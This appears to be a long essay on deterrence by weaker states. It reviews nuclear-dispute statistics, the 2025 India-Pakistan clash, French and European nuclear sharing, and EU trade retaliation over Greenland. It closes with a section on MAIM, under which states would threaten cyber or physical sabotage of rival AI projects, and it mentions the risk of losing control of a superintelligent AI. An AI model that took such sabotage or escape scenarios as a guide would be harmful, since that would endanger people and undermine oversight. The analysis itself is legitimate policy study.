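The Swiss threat was easier to believe than Taiwan's would be. Switzerland would have lost a valuable railway, but its economy depended less on the tunnels than Taiwan's does on chips. Soldiers in the mountains could also have waited until an invasion was unmistakable before destroying the tunnels. Taiwan would have to act quickly to destroy chip factories that are near its cities and employ tens of thousands of people.

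In both cases, the threat is most believable if the defender expects to lose the asset anyway. A government has little reason to save a factory for an occupier that will confiscate it, but much more if the occupier promises to leave the owners and workers in place. A defender that has prepared demolitions therefore still needs the will to resist. A Swiss government that accepted a German ultimatum would probably have handed over the tunnels intact.

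An attacker is more likely to believe in a loss that the invasion itself would cause, because it does not depend on the defender choosing to harm itself. Germany could not have seized Switzerland's reputation as an independent financial center, and China could not force foreign suppliers to keep TSMC's machines running. But China would still have the island, which may be most of what it wants.

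## What statistical studies of disputes show

The confrontations described so far are well known because something dramatic happened or nearly did, so they may be a poor guide to how weaker states usually fare. Political scientists have tried to avoid this problem by listing every international dispute or crisis over many decades and testing which factors affected the outcomes. Nearly all of these studies are about nuclear weapons, which are easier to compare across countries than rockets or demolition charges.

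### When only one state has the bomb

A common method is to record, for every pair of states in every year, whether they threatened force, used it, or went to war. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, applied this method to data going back to the late nineteenth century. He found that disputes and wars were both more likely when only one of the two states had nuclear weapons, and that war was far less likely when both did. If he is right, a weaker state facing a nuclear-armed rival would have a strong reason to get nuclear weapons of its own.

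The second result implied, implausibly, that pairs of nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Bell and Miller traced the exaggeration to a computational error in *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation* (2013). In their full reanalysis, *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), they found that two nuclear states were not significantly less likely to go to war with each other. When only one state had the bomb, they found more low-level conflict but not more war.

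This doesn't show that nuclear weapons fail to prevent war. As with the French bomb, peace is weak evidence when war is rare anyway, and there are too few nuclear pairs to compensate. Suppose similar pairs without the bomb fight one war every thousand years. Over 500 such years, there would be a 61 percent chance of no war even if nuclear weapons had no effect.

Bell and Miller suggest that pairs in which only one state has nuclear weapons have more disputes because states expand their interests after acquiring these weapons, and so quarrel with more countries. If so, getting the bomb does not necessarily make a weaker state's existing enemy more aggressive. The estimates also depend on which pairs researchers include, since most pairs of states are too distant or too weak to fight each other.

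Indirect conflict, in which states fight through others, may explain some of the mixed results. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added it to the usual data and found significantly more of it between nuclear-armed states. Some of the violence that nuclear weapons prevent between rivals may therefore move to weaker countries.

### How the weapons are deployed

Vipin Narang, a political scientist then at MIT, objected that these studies treat all nuclear states as equivalent. *What Does it Take to Deter?* (2013) sorts the smaller nuclear powers by posture, meaning what weapons a state deploys, who controls them and when it would use them. A state with a catalytic posture uses its weapons mainly to get a powerful patron to step in. A state with an assured retaliation posture threatens to answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. A state with an asymmetric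 escalation posture threatens to use nuclear weapons first, and early, against a conventional invasion.

Narang compared how often other states started and escalated conflicts with countries in each group. Only asymmetric escalation deterred other states from both starting and escalating conflicts. Small arsenals had little deterrent effect, and assured retaliation did not deter intense conventional conflict. These results suggest that a few well-hidden weapons will not protect a state from every kind of attack.

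Only France and, since 1998, Pakistan have had an asymmetric escalation posture, according to the classification that Arms Control Wonk's *Nuclear Postures* (2015) discusses. The main finding therefore rests on two countries, even though the dataset may contain thousands of yearly observations. France adds little evidence because there are several other possible explanations for why the Soviet Union did not attack it. Pakistan is a better test because it had the same hostile neighbor before and after it changed its posture.

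Narang (2010), in *Posturing for Peace?*, compared the India-Pakistan rivalry before and after 1998, when Pakistan moved from a catalytic posture to asymmetric escalation while India kept to assured retaliation. Narang concluded that Pakistan's new posture did more to deter Indian conventional attacks, but also let Pakistan pursue limited aims more aggressively. After gunmen attacked India's parliament in late 2001, for example, India massed its army on the border for ten months but did not invade.

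There are other explanations for that restraint. The Indian army took so long to mobilize that it lost the chance of surprise, and in 2004 it adopted a plan for faster, smaller attacks. Both countries also tested nuclear weapons openly in 1998, so more than posture changed that year. The scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF reviewed Narang's later book in *ISSF Roundtable 7-17*, where opinions of the statistics ranged from "state-of-the-art" to "weakest link". Narang worried there that his results might encourage states to adopt a posture that makes accidental nuclear use more likely.

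### The fighting of May 2025

On April 22, 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On May 7 India struck nine sites, including some in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland, and lost an undisclosed number of aircraft in the air battle that followed. By May 10 India had hit several Pakistani air bases, one of them near army headquarters in Rawalpindi, and Pakistan had fired missiles and drones at Indian bases. A ceasefire began that day.

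Pakistan's posture did not deter this attack, which was much more intense than earlier ones. India had stayed on its own side of the Line of Control during the Kargil fighting in 1999. It sent commandos across in 2016, bombed a site inside Pakistan in 2019, and struck targets across the country in 2025. Each time, it learned that it could go a little further without a nuclear reply. Suppose India values a limited strike at 1.5 and a nuclear war at -200. The strike isn't worthwhile at a 1 percent risk of nuclear war, but it becomes worthwhile if two earlier strikes have persuaded Indian leaders that the risk is only half a percent.

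But India sent no ground forces into Pakistan, and the fighting lasted four days. Narang's finding therefore still seems plausible for an invasion, which Pakistan designed its posture to deter, but it looks much weaker for strikes from a distance.

Stratheia's *Deterrence Escalation Control in the 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* argues that Pakistan's arsenal has effectively neutralized India's conventional advantage. But it also cites Pakistan's new conventionally armed Fatah missiles as a sign that the country is preparing to fight limited wars. Pakistan would have less need for these missiles if its nuclear weapons had neutralized India's advantage. Nautilus Institute's *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* notes that nuclear signals in the region are partly meant to get third parties to calm the crisis. American diplomats pressed for the ceasefire in 2025, so some of India's apparent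 caution may have been a response to foreign pressure.

### Whether the larger arsenal wins

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, found that the state with more nuclear weapons is more likely to win a crisis between nuclear states. He examined 26 pairings of nuclear states in crises between 1946 and 2001, controlling for conventional power, the stakes and whether a state could retaliate after a first strike. He argued that a state with a larger arsenal would suffer less in a nuclear war and is therefore willing to run a greater risk of one.

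In the earlier brinkmanship example, with a prize worth 10, the stronger side would accept a nuclear risk of up to 5 percent and the weaker side up to 10 percent. If the stronger side could destroy three-quarters of the weaker side's weapons first, it would lose 50 instead of 200 in a nuclear war. It would then accept a risk of up to 20 percent, and the weaker side would have to back down.

But a larger arsenal doesn't help in this way if the weaker side's weapons can survive an attack. It could only increase the weaker side's losses, and de Gaulle had already answered that a country can die only once. Charles Glaser, a leading scholar of nuclear strategy, made a similar objection to Kroenig's later book in a discussion hosted by H-Diplo/ISSF, arguing that Kroenig had not overcome the long-standing case that superiority means little once each side can destroy the other.

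The statistics are also fragile. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, reran Kroenig's analysis. His data list each pairing twice, once from each state's point of view, although one state's victory is the other's failure. Kroenig tried to correct for this, but a coding error grouped the entries into 17 clusters instead of 26.

In Kroenig's original analysis, the chance of so strong a result if superiority made no difference was about 0.3 percent. Correcting the error raises that chance to 4 percent, and a method better suited to small samples raises it to 7 percent, above the usual 5 percent limit. Higgins and colleagues then questioned how Kroenig had coded particular crises.

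| Crisis | Kroenig's coding | Proposed revision |
|---|---|---|
| Korean War, 1950 | Stalemate for the Soviet Union | Soviet victory |
| Berlin Wall, 1961 | France counts as a nuclear state | Leave France out, as it had no usable arsenal until 1964 |
| Congo, 1964 | A crisis between the superpowers | Leave out, as the United States was barely involved |
| Six Day War, 1967 | Israel counts as a nuclear state | Leave out, as the CIA thought Israel had no weapons yet |
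| Ussuri River, 1969 | Soviet victory | Stalemate |
| Taiwan Strait, 1995 | American victory | Stalemate |
| India and Pakistan, 1999 and 2001 | One side has nuclear superiority | No clear superiority |

The Ussuri River crisis shows how hard it can be to judge who won a dispute. Soviet nuclear threats led China to negotiate, which Gerson counts as a success for Moscow. But Chinese troops stayed on the disputed island, so Higgins and colleagues call the crisis a stalemate. Both descriptions are reasonable, and in a dataset this small a few such choices can decide the result.

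They calculated that anyone who gives the full set of revisions even a 5 percent chance of being right should no longer consider the effect significant, including by the looser 10 percent standard. The corrected result was already close to that limit, so this finding is less damning than it sounds. A more basic problem is that the state with more nuclear weapons also had stronger conventional forces in all but two crises, so it is almost impossible to tell which advantage mattered.

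Kroenig also counts compromise, stalemate and defeat as failures. A stalemate may be enough for a weaker side that only wants to keep what it has. When Higgins and colleagues treated stalemate and compromise as a middle category, the effect of superiority was no longer significant at the usual level.

Higgins and colleagues found a more consistent link between winning a dispute and having an assured second-strike force. This supports the view that a weaker side should spend money on making its weapons survivable before building more of them. But the result comes from the same small dataset, and the states with the most survivable forces were mostly the superpowers, which had many other advantages. The researchers themselves warn against drawing strong conclusions from it.

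### Demands backed by nuclear weapons

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) studied more than 200 compellent threats, or demands backed by force, from 1918 to 2001. They found that nuclear states were no more likely than others to get their way, which is nearly the opposite of what Kroenig concluded in the same journal issue. They argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory and that using them would do a state more harm than most demands are worth.

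The two studies cover different cases. Kroenig includes only crises between nuclear states, regardless of who made the demand. Sechser and Fuhrmann include threats against non-nuclear states but leave out crises in which nobody made a clear demand. In *Militarized Compellent Threats*, the 2011 article that introduced these data, Sechser points out that the standard lists of disputes and crises do not separate deterrent threats from compellent ones. The distinction matters because a weapon that is good at preventing an attack can be bad at extracting a concession. Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, attribute much of the case for superiority to confusing the two kinds of threat.

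Kroenig criticized Sechser and Fuhrmann's rival study on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. Its data implied that conventional military strength didn't help threats succeed either, which he thought must be wrong. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that bargaining theory predicts exactly this, because stronger states make larger demands. Another post on the blog accepted their reply but argued that it undermined their main result. If states without the bomb demand concessions worth 5, nuclear states demand concessions worth 10, and both succeed 30 percent of the time, the nuclear states gain twice as much.

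Sechser and Fuhrmann extended their argument in a 2017 book, *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*. Its chapter *Standoffs* examines the claim that nuclear states have an advantage even when they never mention their weapons. The Stimson Center notes that Kroenig's later book looks at many of the same cases and reaches a different conclusion. Its reviewer thought the argument depended on a few very dangerous crises, and that cases like Congo and Angola should carry little weight.

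Results may change with the cases and coding partly because crises are too different to average. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that they operate by different logics. Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, add that states often see a confrontation coming and can avoid it. Those that stay in tend to be evenly matched in commitment and capability, so nobody can predict the winner. This does not apply to surprise threats, because the target has no chance to avoid the confrontation.

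If Kroenig is right, a small nuclear state should expect a larger one to push harder in a crisis, and should fear losing even when both could do terrible damage. Sechser and Fuhrmann's findings suggest instead that the small state can refuse most nuclear-backed demands but can't use its own bomb to demand much. Their conclusion seems safer to rely on for a state that is only defending itself, because their sample is larger and Kroenig's result depends on many disputed choices.

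### Goliath's curse

Strong states direct most of their demands at much weaker ones, yet these demands often fail. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) explains the failures with a model in which the target cares about its reputation. Giving in to one demand may invite more, from the same state or from others that are watching.

Suppose a strong state demands something worth 5 to a weaker one, and refusing would mean a war in which the weaker state loses 20. If no more demands would follow, the weaker state should give in. But if giving in would lead to further demands worth another 18, it would lose 23 in total, so fighting is the better choice. The strong state could still avoid war by asking for less or offering something in return, but to do so it has to know how much the weaker state fears further demands. Sechser argues that powerful states are especially likely to underestimate this fear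 and demand too much.

His example is Finland in 1939. The Soviet Union demanded land near Leningrad and a naval base, and offered a larger but mostly empty territory in exchange. Finland refused, partly because it doubted that the demands would end there. The Soviet Union attacked and eventually took more land than it had first asked for, but it lost more than 100,000 soldiers, and Finland stayed independent.

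Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) write in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that coercion needs both a credible threat if the target refuses and a credible promise of restraint if it complies. A state strong enough to take everything has trouble making that promise. This makes a weaker state more willing to resist, so the weaker state's threats are easier to believe.

A large gap in power is still dangerous for the weaker side. A strong state that underestimates its target's resolve may start a war that both would have preferred to avoid, as happened in Finland. *Unfair Fights*, which extends existing bargaining models of war, finds that preventive conflict is more likely when the initial gap is larger. A very weak state that begins to arm may therefore be in more danger than one already close to catching up.

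### Attacks that never became disputes

Successful deterrence is hard to detect in all of these studies. If a threat is effective enough, the stronger side never makes a demand, so there is no dispute to record. The disputes that do occur involve the most determined or overconfident opponents.

Take 100 imaginary rivalries, in half of which the weaker side has a strong threat.

| | Strong threat | Weak threat |
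|---|---|---|
| Rivalries | 50 | 50 |
| Stronger side makes a demand | 5 | 40 |
| War follows | 4 | 12 |
| Wars per dispute | 80% | 30% |
| Wars per rivalry | 8% | 24% |

Strong threats prevented two-thirds of the wars, but a researcher who looked only at disputes would conclude that they make war much more likely. Studies of every pair of states in every year avoid this mistake because they include the years without disputes. But they can't show whether a threat prevented an attack in a given year or nobody wanted to attack. They can also make weapons look like a cause of conflict, because endangered states are more likely to arm.

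Records of what leaders considered and rejected are the best way to find the cases that studies of disputes miss. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear program in 1963 and 1964, but this would not count as a dispute because the United States never openly threatened an attack. Historians know about the discussions only because the government later released its files. The equivalent files for most crises since the 1990s, including the one in May 2025, are still secret.

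## European states together: whether a threat can be shared

Most statistical studies compare states in pairs, but a strong state usually worries several weaker ones at once. Together, the weaker states have more money, territory and weapons than any one of them. But someone still has to carry out the threat, and each government may hope that another will.

### Gallois and the second center of decision

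Gallois thought that no country could share a nuclear threat, because a government would risk destruction only to save its own nation. By this reasoning, an American promise to protect France was empty, and so was a French promise to protect West Germany.

De Gaulle shared Gallois's doubts about the American promise to defend Europe, but not all of his doubts about a French promise to defend Germany. According to Tertrais, he told President Kennedy that the Rhine was narrower than the Atlantic, so France was more closely tied to Germany's defense than the United States was to France's. A nearby ally's defeat is partly a defeat for the state protecting it, which makes the risk easier to share than Gallois allowed.

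British officials argued instead that their own force gave the Western alliance a "second center of decision", so Soviet leaders could not simply count on the American president to be cautious. Beaufre made the same case for the French force. In 1964 he proposed that the allies plan together and coordinate their moves in a crisis and their nuclear strikes if war came.

In the earlier example, the prize is worth 10, retaliation would do 200 in damage, and a 5 percent chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack. If the United States has a 3 percent chance of retaliating and France has a 4 percent chance, neither deters the attack alone. The chance that at least one of them retaliates is 1 − (0.97 × 0.96), or about 7 percent, which is enough.

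The example assumes that the two forces are equally destructive and that the two leaders decide independently. If French weapons would do only 50 in damage, the combined expected loss falls to about 8, and the attack goes ahead. The two leaders would also be watching the same crisis and talking to each other, so whatever made one hesitate would probably affect the other. Tertrais thinks the argument suited France better than Britain because Soviet leaders probably saw Paris as more independent of Washington. But de Gaulle rarely used it, preferring to stress national independence.

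### France as a trigger

A more aggressive version of the idea was that France could force the United States to use its nuclear weapons. If American leaders hesitated during a Soviet invasion, a French nuclear strike would turn the fighting into a nuclear war. The Soviet Union might then attack American forces too, or the United States might launch its nuclear weapons first.

Tertrais finds that Aron and Beaufre, whom many writers have credited with this trigger idea, did not want France to fire its weapons to drag the Americans in, though both saw the weapons' existence as useful to the alliance. Prime Minister Michel Debré denied that the trigger was official policy.

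In private, de Gaulle believed that the French force could trigger the use of allied nuclear weapons. He called it "the starter" and compared France to a man walking through an ammunition depot with a lighter, who would be the first to blow up if he lit it but would take everyone around him with him. He also told his son-in-law, General Alain de Boissieu, that once French troops had tactical nuclear weapons, the allied command could not count on their help without using its own nuclear weapons first or at the same time. Giscard d'Estaing later referred at least twice to de Gaulle's belief in the trigger. This evidence is mostly remembered conversations, but it fits what French commanders said publicly. In 1975 the head of the army said that tactical weapons should make the allies give up flexible response.

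Using the French nuclear force to trigger an American strike threatened the United States as well as the Soviet Union, and the United States had ways to avoid being drawn in. Washington could have told Moscow that it had no part in the French strike, and Moscow would have had good reason to retaliate only against France. If there was a 10 percent chance that France would fire and a 30 percent chance that the United States would then follow, the trigger added only 3 percentage points to the chance of an American strike. It also gave the United States a reason to oppose the French program, as McNamara did.

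### The Multilateral Force and the Ottawa declaration

In the early 1960s the United States proposed the Multilateral Force, a nuclear force it would own jointly with its NATO allies. The force was to have 25 surface ships with 200 Polaris missiles and crews from several NATO countries on each ship. Firing the missiles would have required American consent and, in most versions of the plan, the consent of other members. Because the United States could still refuse, the force offered little protection to an ally that doubted American willingness to fire. De Gaulle and Gallois considered it incompatible with a real national deterrent. Britain was unenthusiastic, and President Johnson let the plan drop at the end of 1964.

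NATO settled on sharing nuclear planning. Desmaele and Cooper (2026) recount in *A hole in the nuclear umbrella?* that some allies had earlier held one of the two keys to American missiles on their soil and could probably have launched them alone. The Kennedy administration thought this too dangerous. In 1966, NATO instead created the Nuclear Planning Group to let allies discuss when and how the alliance might use nuclear weapons, though France has never joined the group.

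In June 1974 NATO's fifteen members declared at Ottawa that the British and French forces contributed to the "overall strengthening of the deterrence of the Alliance". The declaration was close to Beaufre's position, and France could accept it because it did not oblige France to fire its weapons to defend anyone else. Two years later General Méry spoke of "enlarged sanctuarization", meaning that French weapons would protect some territory beyond France. Tertrais considers this almost the closest France came to an open policy of extended deterrence during the Cold War.

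### Macron's forward deterrence

In 2020 Macron offered European governments a dialogue about French nuclear weapons, but few showed much interest. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and Trump's return to office changed that. In July 2025 Britain and France declared at Northwood, a British military headquarters, that they could coordinate their nuclear forces and that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both. OSW's *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe*, a Polish analysis, points out that this wording leaves both allies and enemies unsure what the response would be.

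Macron made a broader offer, which he called forward deterrence, in his speech of March 2, 2026, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*. He named Britain, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden and Denmark as partners. They could visit strategic sites, and their conventional forces could join French nuclear exercises. France might also send aircraft from its nuclear force to their bases. In return, the partners would help Europe develop missile warning, air defense and long-range conventional missiles, so that it could handle a serious war without escalating to nuclear weapons.

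Fayet (2026), in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen*, explains that France might send an armed aircraft to an ally as a signal in a crisis, but would not store nuclear weapons there permanently, despite some newspaper reports that it would station them abroad. Spreading aircraft across the continent also protects the French force. Macron compared this dispersal to the way submarines disappear into the ocean. To destroy the aircraft on the ground, Russia would have to find them and then attack several countries, which would bring those countries into the war.

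France keeps the planning to itself and defines its own vital interests, and the French president alone would still decide whether to fire. Macron's stated reason was that the constitution gives this power to the president, who answers to French voters. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids France to hand control of its weapons to another state. Sharing the decision could also weaken deterrence. If eight partners each had a veto, one hesitant government could prevent retaliation, and Russia could concentrate on frightening that government.

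Macron also ruled out a strict guarantee, arguing that it would lower the threshold for using nuclear weapons and reduce adversaries' uncertainty. He may be right, but without a guarantee France's partners are uncertain too. Poland, for example, can host French aircraft for years without learning whether France would use them to defend it.

### Whether the offer is believable

Desmaele and Cooper doubt that a European nuclear umbrella would be more credible than the American one, since they see no reason why "trading Paris or London for Tallinn" should be easier to believe than trading New York for Paris. They would rather Europe spent the money on long-range conventional missiles, which countries without nuclear weapons could own and fire themselves. Their plan relies mainly on deterrence by denial, although the missiles could also hit arms factories and airfields inside Russia.

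Proportional deterrence partly answers their question. If seizing part of Estonia is worth 2 to Russia and French retaliation would do 200 in damage, a 1 percent chance of retaliation is enough to offset the gain. But if a French president expected to lose Paris in return, Russia might doubt that the chance was even 1 percent. France also has no small nuclear response to a small attack, apart from its single warning strike. The Atlantic Council's *What Macron’s changes to French nuclear policy mean for European security* (2026) notes that Russia has about 1,500 nonstrategic warheads, while Macron again rejected tactical use.

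The Atlantic Council also notes that Macron's list left out Finland, Norway and the Baltic states, which all border Russia. The countries that most need reassurance therefore had the weakest visible connection to the French force. *Macron adds European flavour to French deterrence* (2026), from Estonia's ICDS, called the offer "a small step" toward a European deterrent.

France's 2027 presidential election adds another doubt, because Jordan Bardella, a leading contender, opposes giving the French deterrent a larger European role. ICDS says Macron coordinated the speech with some partners partly to make the policy hard for a successor to reverse. But a successor could still cancel exercises quickly and would have sole authority over the weapons.

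Since March, the partners have moved from statements to joint exercises. France and Germany set up a nuclear steering group on the day of the speech, apparently with tacit American support (Höller, *France, Germany create panel to advance shared nuclear deterrence plans*, 2026). In July, two French Rafales and two German Eurofighters flew together in the first joint drill (Satam, *French Rafales and German Eurofighters Conduct First Joint 'Forward Deterrence' Drill*, 2026). German Chancellor Friedrich Merz then announced that German conventional forces would join a French nuclear exercise by the end of the year. He said previous German leaders had refused such offers (South China Morning Post, *France and Germany reach nuclear deal as Europe builds up defences*, 2026).

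In October British Typhoons escorted French Rafales on a simulated nuclear strike. An analyst said this was "a revolution" for a French force that had always operated alone (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France, UK carry out joint airborne nuclear-strike exercise for first time*). In November France and Sweden held their first joint nuclear-deterrence exercise, without actual nuclear weapons (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France and Sweden hold first joint nuclear-deterrence exercise*).

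Escorts could help French bombers get through Russian defenses, and more bases would help them survive. The exercises therefore add more clearly to France's ability to strike than to its willingness to do so for another country. Having French crews at a German or Polish base may make France slightly more willing, because an attack there could kill French personnel. But this trip wire protects only the places where the aircraft are.

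### The EU's anti-coercion instrument

Economic threats should be easier to share, because states that carry them out lose money but don't risk the destruction of their cities. The European Union (EU) adopted its anti-coercion instrument in 2023, two years after China blocked imports from Lithuania in a dispute over Taiwan. The instrument applies when another country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to force a political decision on the EU or one of its members.

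The European Commission, the EU's executive, first investigates, normally for up to four months. It then asks the Council, which represents the national governments, to find that coercion is taking place. The Council is supposed to decide within eight to ten weeks. It needs a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 members, together representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The Commission then negotiates with the other country. If that fails, it can propose countermeasures, and representatives of the member states vote on those too. These can include tariffs and limits on services, investment, public contracts and intellectual property.

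No single government can veto the finding, but a few large ones can block it together. Germany and Italy have nearly a third of the EU's population between them, so they could block it with two medium-sized members.

### Greenland and the tariffs of January 2026

In mid-January 2026 Trump threatened new tariffs on eight countries that had sent troops to Greenland, a self-governing Danish territory that he wanted the United States to acquire. The countries were Germany, Denmark, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Sweden, Britain and Norway (DW 2026). The tariffs were to start at 10 percent on February 1 and rise to 25 percent on June 1, in addition to the 15 percent the EU had accepted in a trade deal the previous summer.

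Only six of the eight countries threatened with tariffs were in the EU. *The end of the Turnberry truce* (2026), an analysis from the Brussels research institute Bruegel, called the threat an attempt to divide the EU. The other 21 members could hope to escape the new tariffs by staying quiet, and the targeted members might have escaped them by abandoning Denmark.

Macron reportedly asked the EU to use the anti-coercion instrument. At an emergency meeting on January 18, the member states decided to try diplomacy first, according to Euronews' *EU holds back trade ‘bazooka’ as it seeks diplomatic solution* (2026). A diplomat told Euronews that a qualified majority would support using the instrument this time, but the EU did not plan to act until after February 1.

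The EU could retaliate faster by letting tariffs it had already prepared take effect. In 2025 it had prepared tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, many of them from Republican-led states, and then suspended them when it reached the trade deal. The suspension was due to end on February 7 unless the EU extended it, as The Parliament Magazine's *As Trump ramps up 'coercive' push for Greenland, the EU weighs striking* explained. The European Parliament was also preparing to suspend its approval of the deal.

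On January 21, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Trump ruled out taking Greenland by force. A few hours later, after meeting NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, he dropped the tariffs. He cited a "framework of a future deal" but did not explain its terms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Drops Tariff Threat After ‘Framework’ Greenland Deal* (2026).

The Express Tribune reported that European leaders believed Trump had backed down partly because they had been firmer than in the 2025 negotiations. The timing is consistent with this, but other factors could also explain why he backed down. American share prices had fallen sharply the day before, some Republican senators opposed the plan, and Rutte had given Trump something he could present as a success.

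The European threats probably helped, though the public record does not show how much. The anti-coercion instrument deserves less credit than the €93 billion package. Nobody had triggered it, and a finding of coercion alone could have taken about six months. It had also existed for two years without discouraging Trump from making the threat. He dropped tariffs he had not yet imposed, but did not publicly give up his aim of acquiring Greenland.

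Trade between the EU and the United States is worth about $2 trillion a year, so each side could seriously damage the other's economy. The EU was the weaker side mainly because it depended on the United States for its defense and for help to Ukraine. Its governments had to consider whether Washington would answer tariffs by withdrawing that support.

### Five members and one threat

If five members jointly threaten to retaliate, and each independently has a 60 percent chance of following through, the chance that the threat is carried out depends on how many members are needed to carry it out.

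| Members needed | Chance with all five in the group | Chance if two make separate deals |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99% | 94% |
| Any three | 68% | 22% |
| Four | 34% | 0% |
| All five | 8% | 0% |

The top row resembles an alliance with a second center of decision, where any one nuclear power can retaliate alone, and the bottom row resembles a force in which every member has a veto. Members with the same resolve can make a strong threat or a nearly worthless one, depending on how many must agree to retaliate.

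Members do not decide independently. If all five always made the same choice, the chance would be 60 percent in every row. More often, a large member influences the rest. If it drops out and the other four become only 40 percent likely to follow through, the chance that at least three do so falls from 68 to 18 percent.

The stronger side will try to make separate deals because it doesn't have to satisfy the whole group. As the last column of the table shows, exempting two members from a tariff cuts the chance of retaliation by about two-thirds where three are needed. Weaker states may also seek such deals themselves, as India, Pakistan and Malaysia did over the Strait of Hormuz. EU law makes this harder in trade because members can't negotiate their own tariff agreements, but a government can still trade its vote for a favor in another area.

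Free riding can weaken the group even if the stronger side offers nothing. Suppose each member gains 8 if the coercion ends, each participant loses 3 by retaliating, and three of the five members are enough. If all five take part, each has a net gain of 5. But a member's own participation changes the result only if exactly two of the other four join, which has a 35 percent chance. Joining therefore adds about 2.8 to a member's expected gain, less than the 3 it loses, so each member does better by leaving retaliation to the others. If this reasoning lowers everyone's chance of following through to 40 percent, the group carries out the threat only 32 percent of the time.

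A binding vote changes the incentive. If a majority can commit all five members, one that votes no still loses the 3 whenever the measure passes. Its vote matters only when the others are evenly split, and then voting yes gains it 8 and loses it 3. The EU's common tariffs work this way, because every member has to apply them once they take effect. A coalition of middle powers trying to stop another state from building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would have to create such a rule from scratch.

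But the costs are rarely equal. A tariff war with the United States would hurt Ireland, which sells much of its output there, far more than Bulgaria. If ending the coercion is worth 8 to Ireland but retaliating costs 12, Ireland will vote no even under a binding rule, unless the others compensate it. Members can agree on compensation more easily before a crisis, when none of them knows who the target will be. By January 2026 everyone knew which six EU members were on Trump's list, so the other 21 had less reason to pay for protecting them.

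## Rival states and the threat to disable an AI project

The EU could wait to see whether Trump's tariffs took effect before answering them, and a French submarine could fire after Paris was destroyed, but a government worried about a rival's artificial intelligence might not be able to wait. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. The first state to control such a system might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) takes its definition of this advantage from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described it as enough for "complete world domination". If superintelligence would give a state that advantage, a rival would have to act before the project was finished.

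In March 2025 three Americans, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed a form of deterrence based on this idea. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They called their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Each major power would threaten to disable any rival AI project that looked like a bid for dominance, so none would start one.

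### The argument for MAIM

The argument starts from the claim that a lead in AI could grow very quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think the most likely cause is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. In 2025 the best American and Chinese models were only months apart. But if a recursion made research ten times faster, a six-month head start would equal five years of ordinary progress. The leader could then develop new weapons and defenses faster than anyone could copy them.

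Rivals also have to recognize the danger and distrust any promise of restraint. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), finds it hard to imagine a pledge that would still bind the United States once it had a decisive advantage, because other countries would have lost their usual means of pressure. Delaney adds that the United States might find that disempowering China was not worthwhile, but Chinese leaders could hardly stake their government's survival on that. They would also have to worry that the United States might lose control of its AI, a danger that American allies would share.

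Rivals must also be able to stop the project. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that leading models require billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centers so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Most AI companies also have weak security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Rivals would escalate from spying and covert interference to open cyberattacks, with physical attacks on data centers as a last resort.

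Finally, the leader has to prefer a slowdown to a war. The United States and China would then develop AI gradually, each able to watch the other's projects and disable them if necessary. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this would last for some years, until agreements with inspections could replace it.

MAIM is both a prediction that states will behave this way and a recommendation that they should. Delaney estimates how likely the prediction is to hold if the United States leads. He sees about a 70 percent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment. If it does, he sees a 60 percent chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and if that happens, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. The result is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. Raising each by ten percentage points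 gives 39 percent, and lowering each by ten gives 15 percent.

### A threat to the prize

France threatened to destroy Soviet cities if the Soviet Union attacked. Under MAIM, a state instead threatens to wreck the AI project its rival hopes to gain from, much as Switzerland could have wrecked its tunnels or Taiwan its chip plants. But Switzerland and Taiwan would be destroying their own property, whereas a state carrying out the MAIM threat would have to attack its rival's.

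The MAIM threat is in one way more credible than the French one. French retaliation would have come too late to protect anything, but sabotage might prevent the loss the trailing state fears. Suppose that state counts being dominated as a loss of 100 and a nuclear war as a loss of 1,000, and that sabotage has an 80 percent chance of stopping the project. Sabotage is then the better choice if its chance of setting off a nuclear war is below about 8 percent. If the trailing state sees only a 50 percent chance that the project would let its rival dominate it, the limit drops to about 4 percent.

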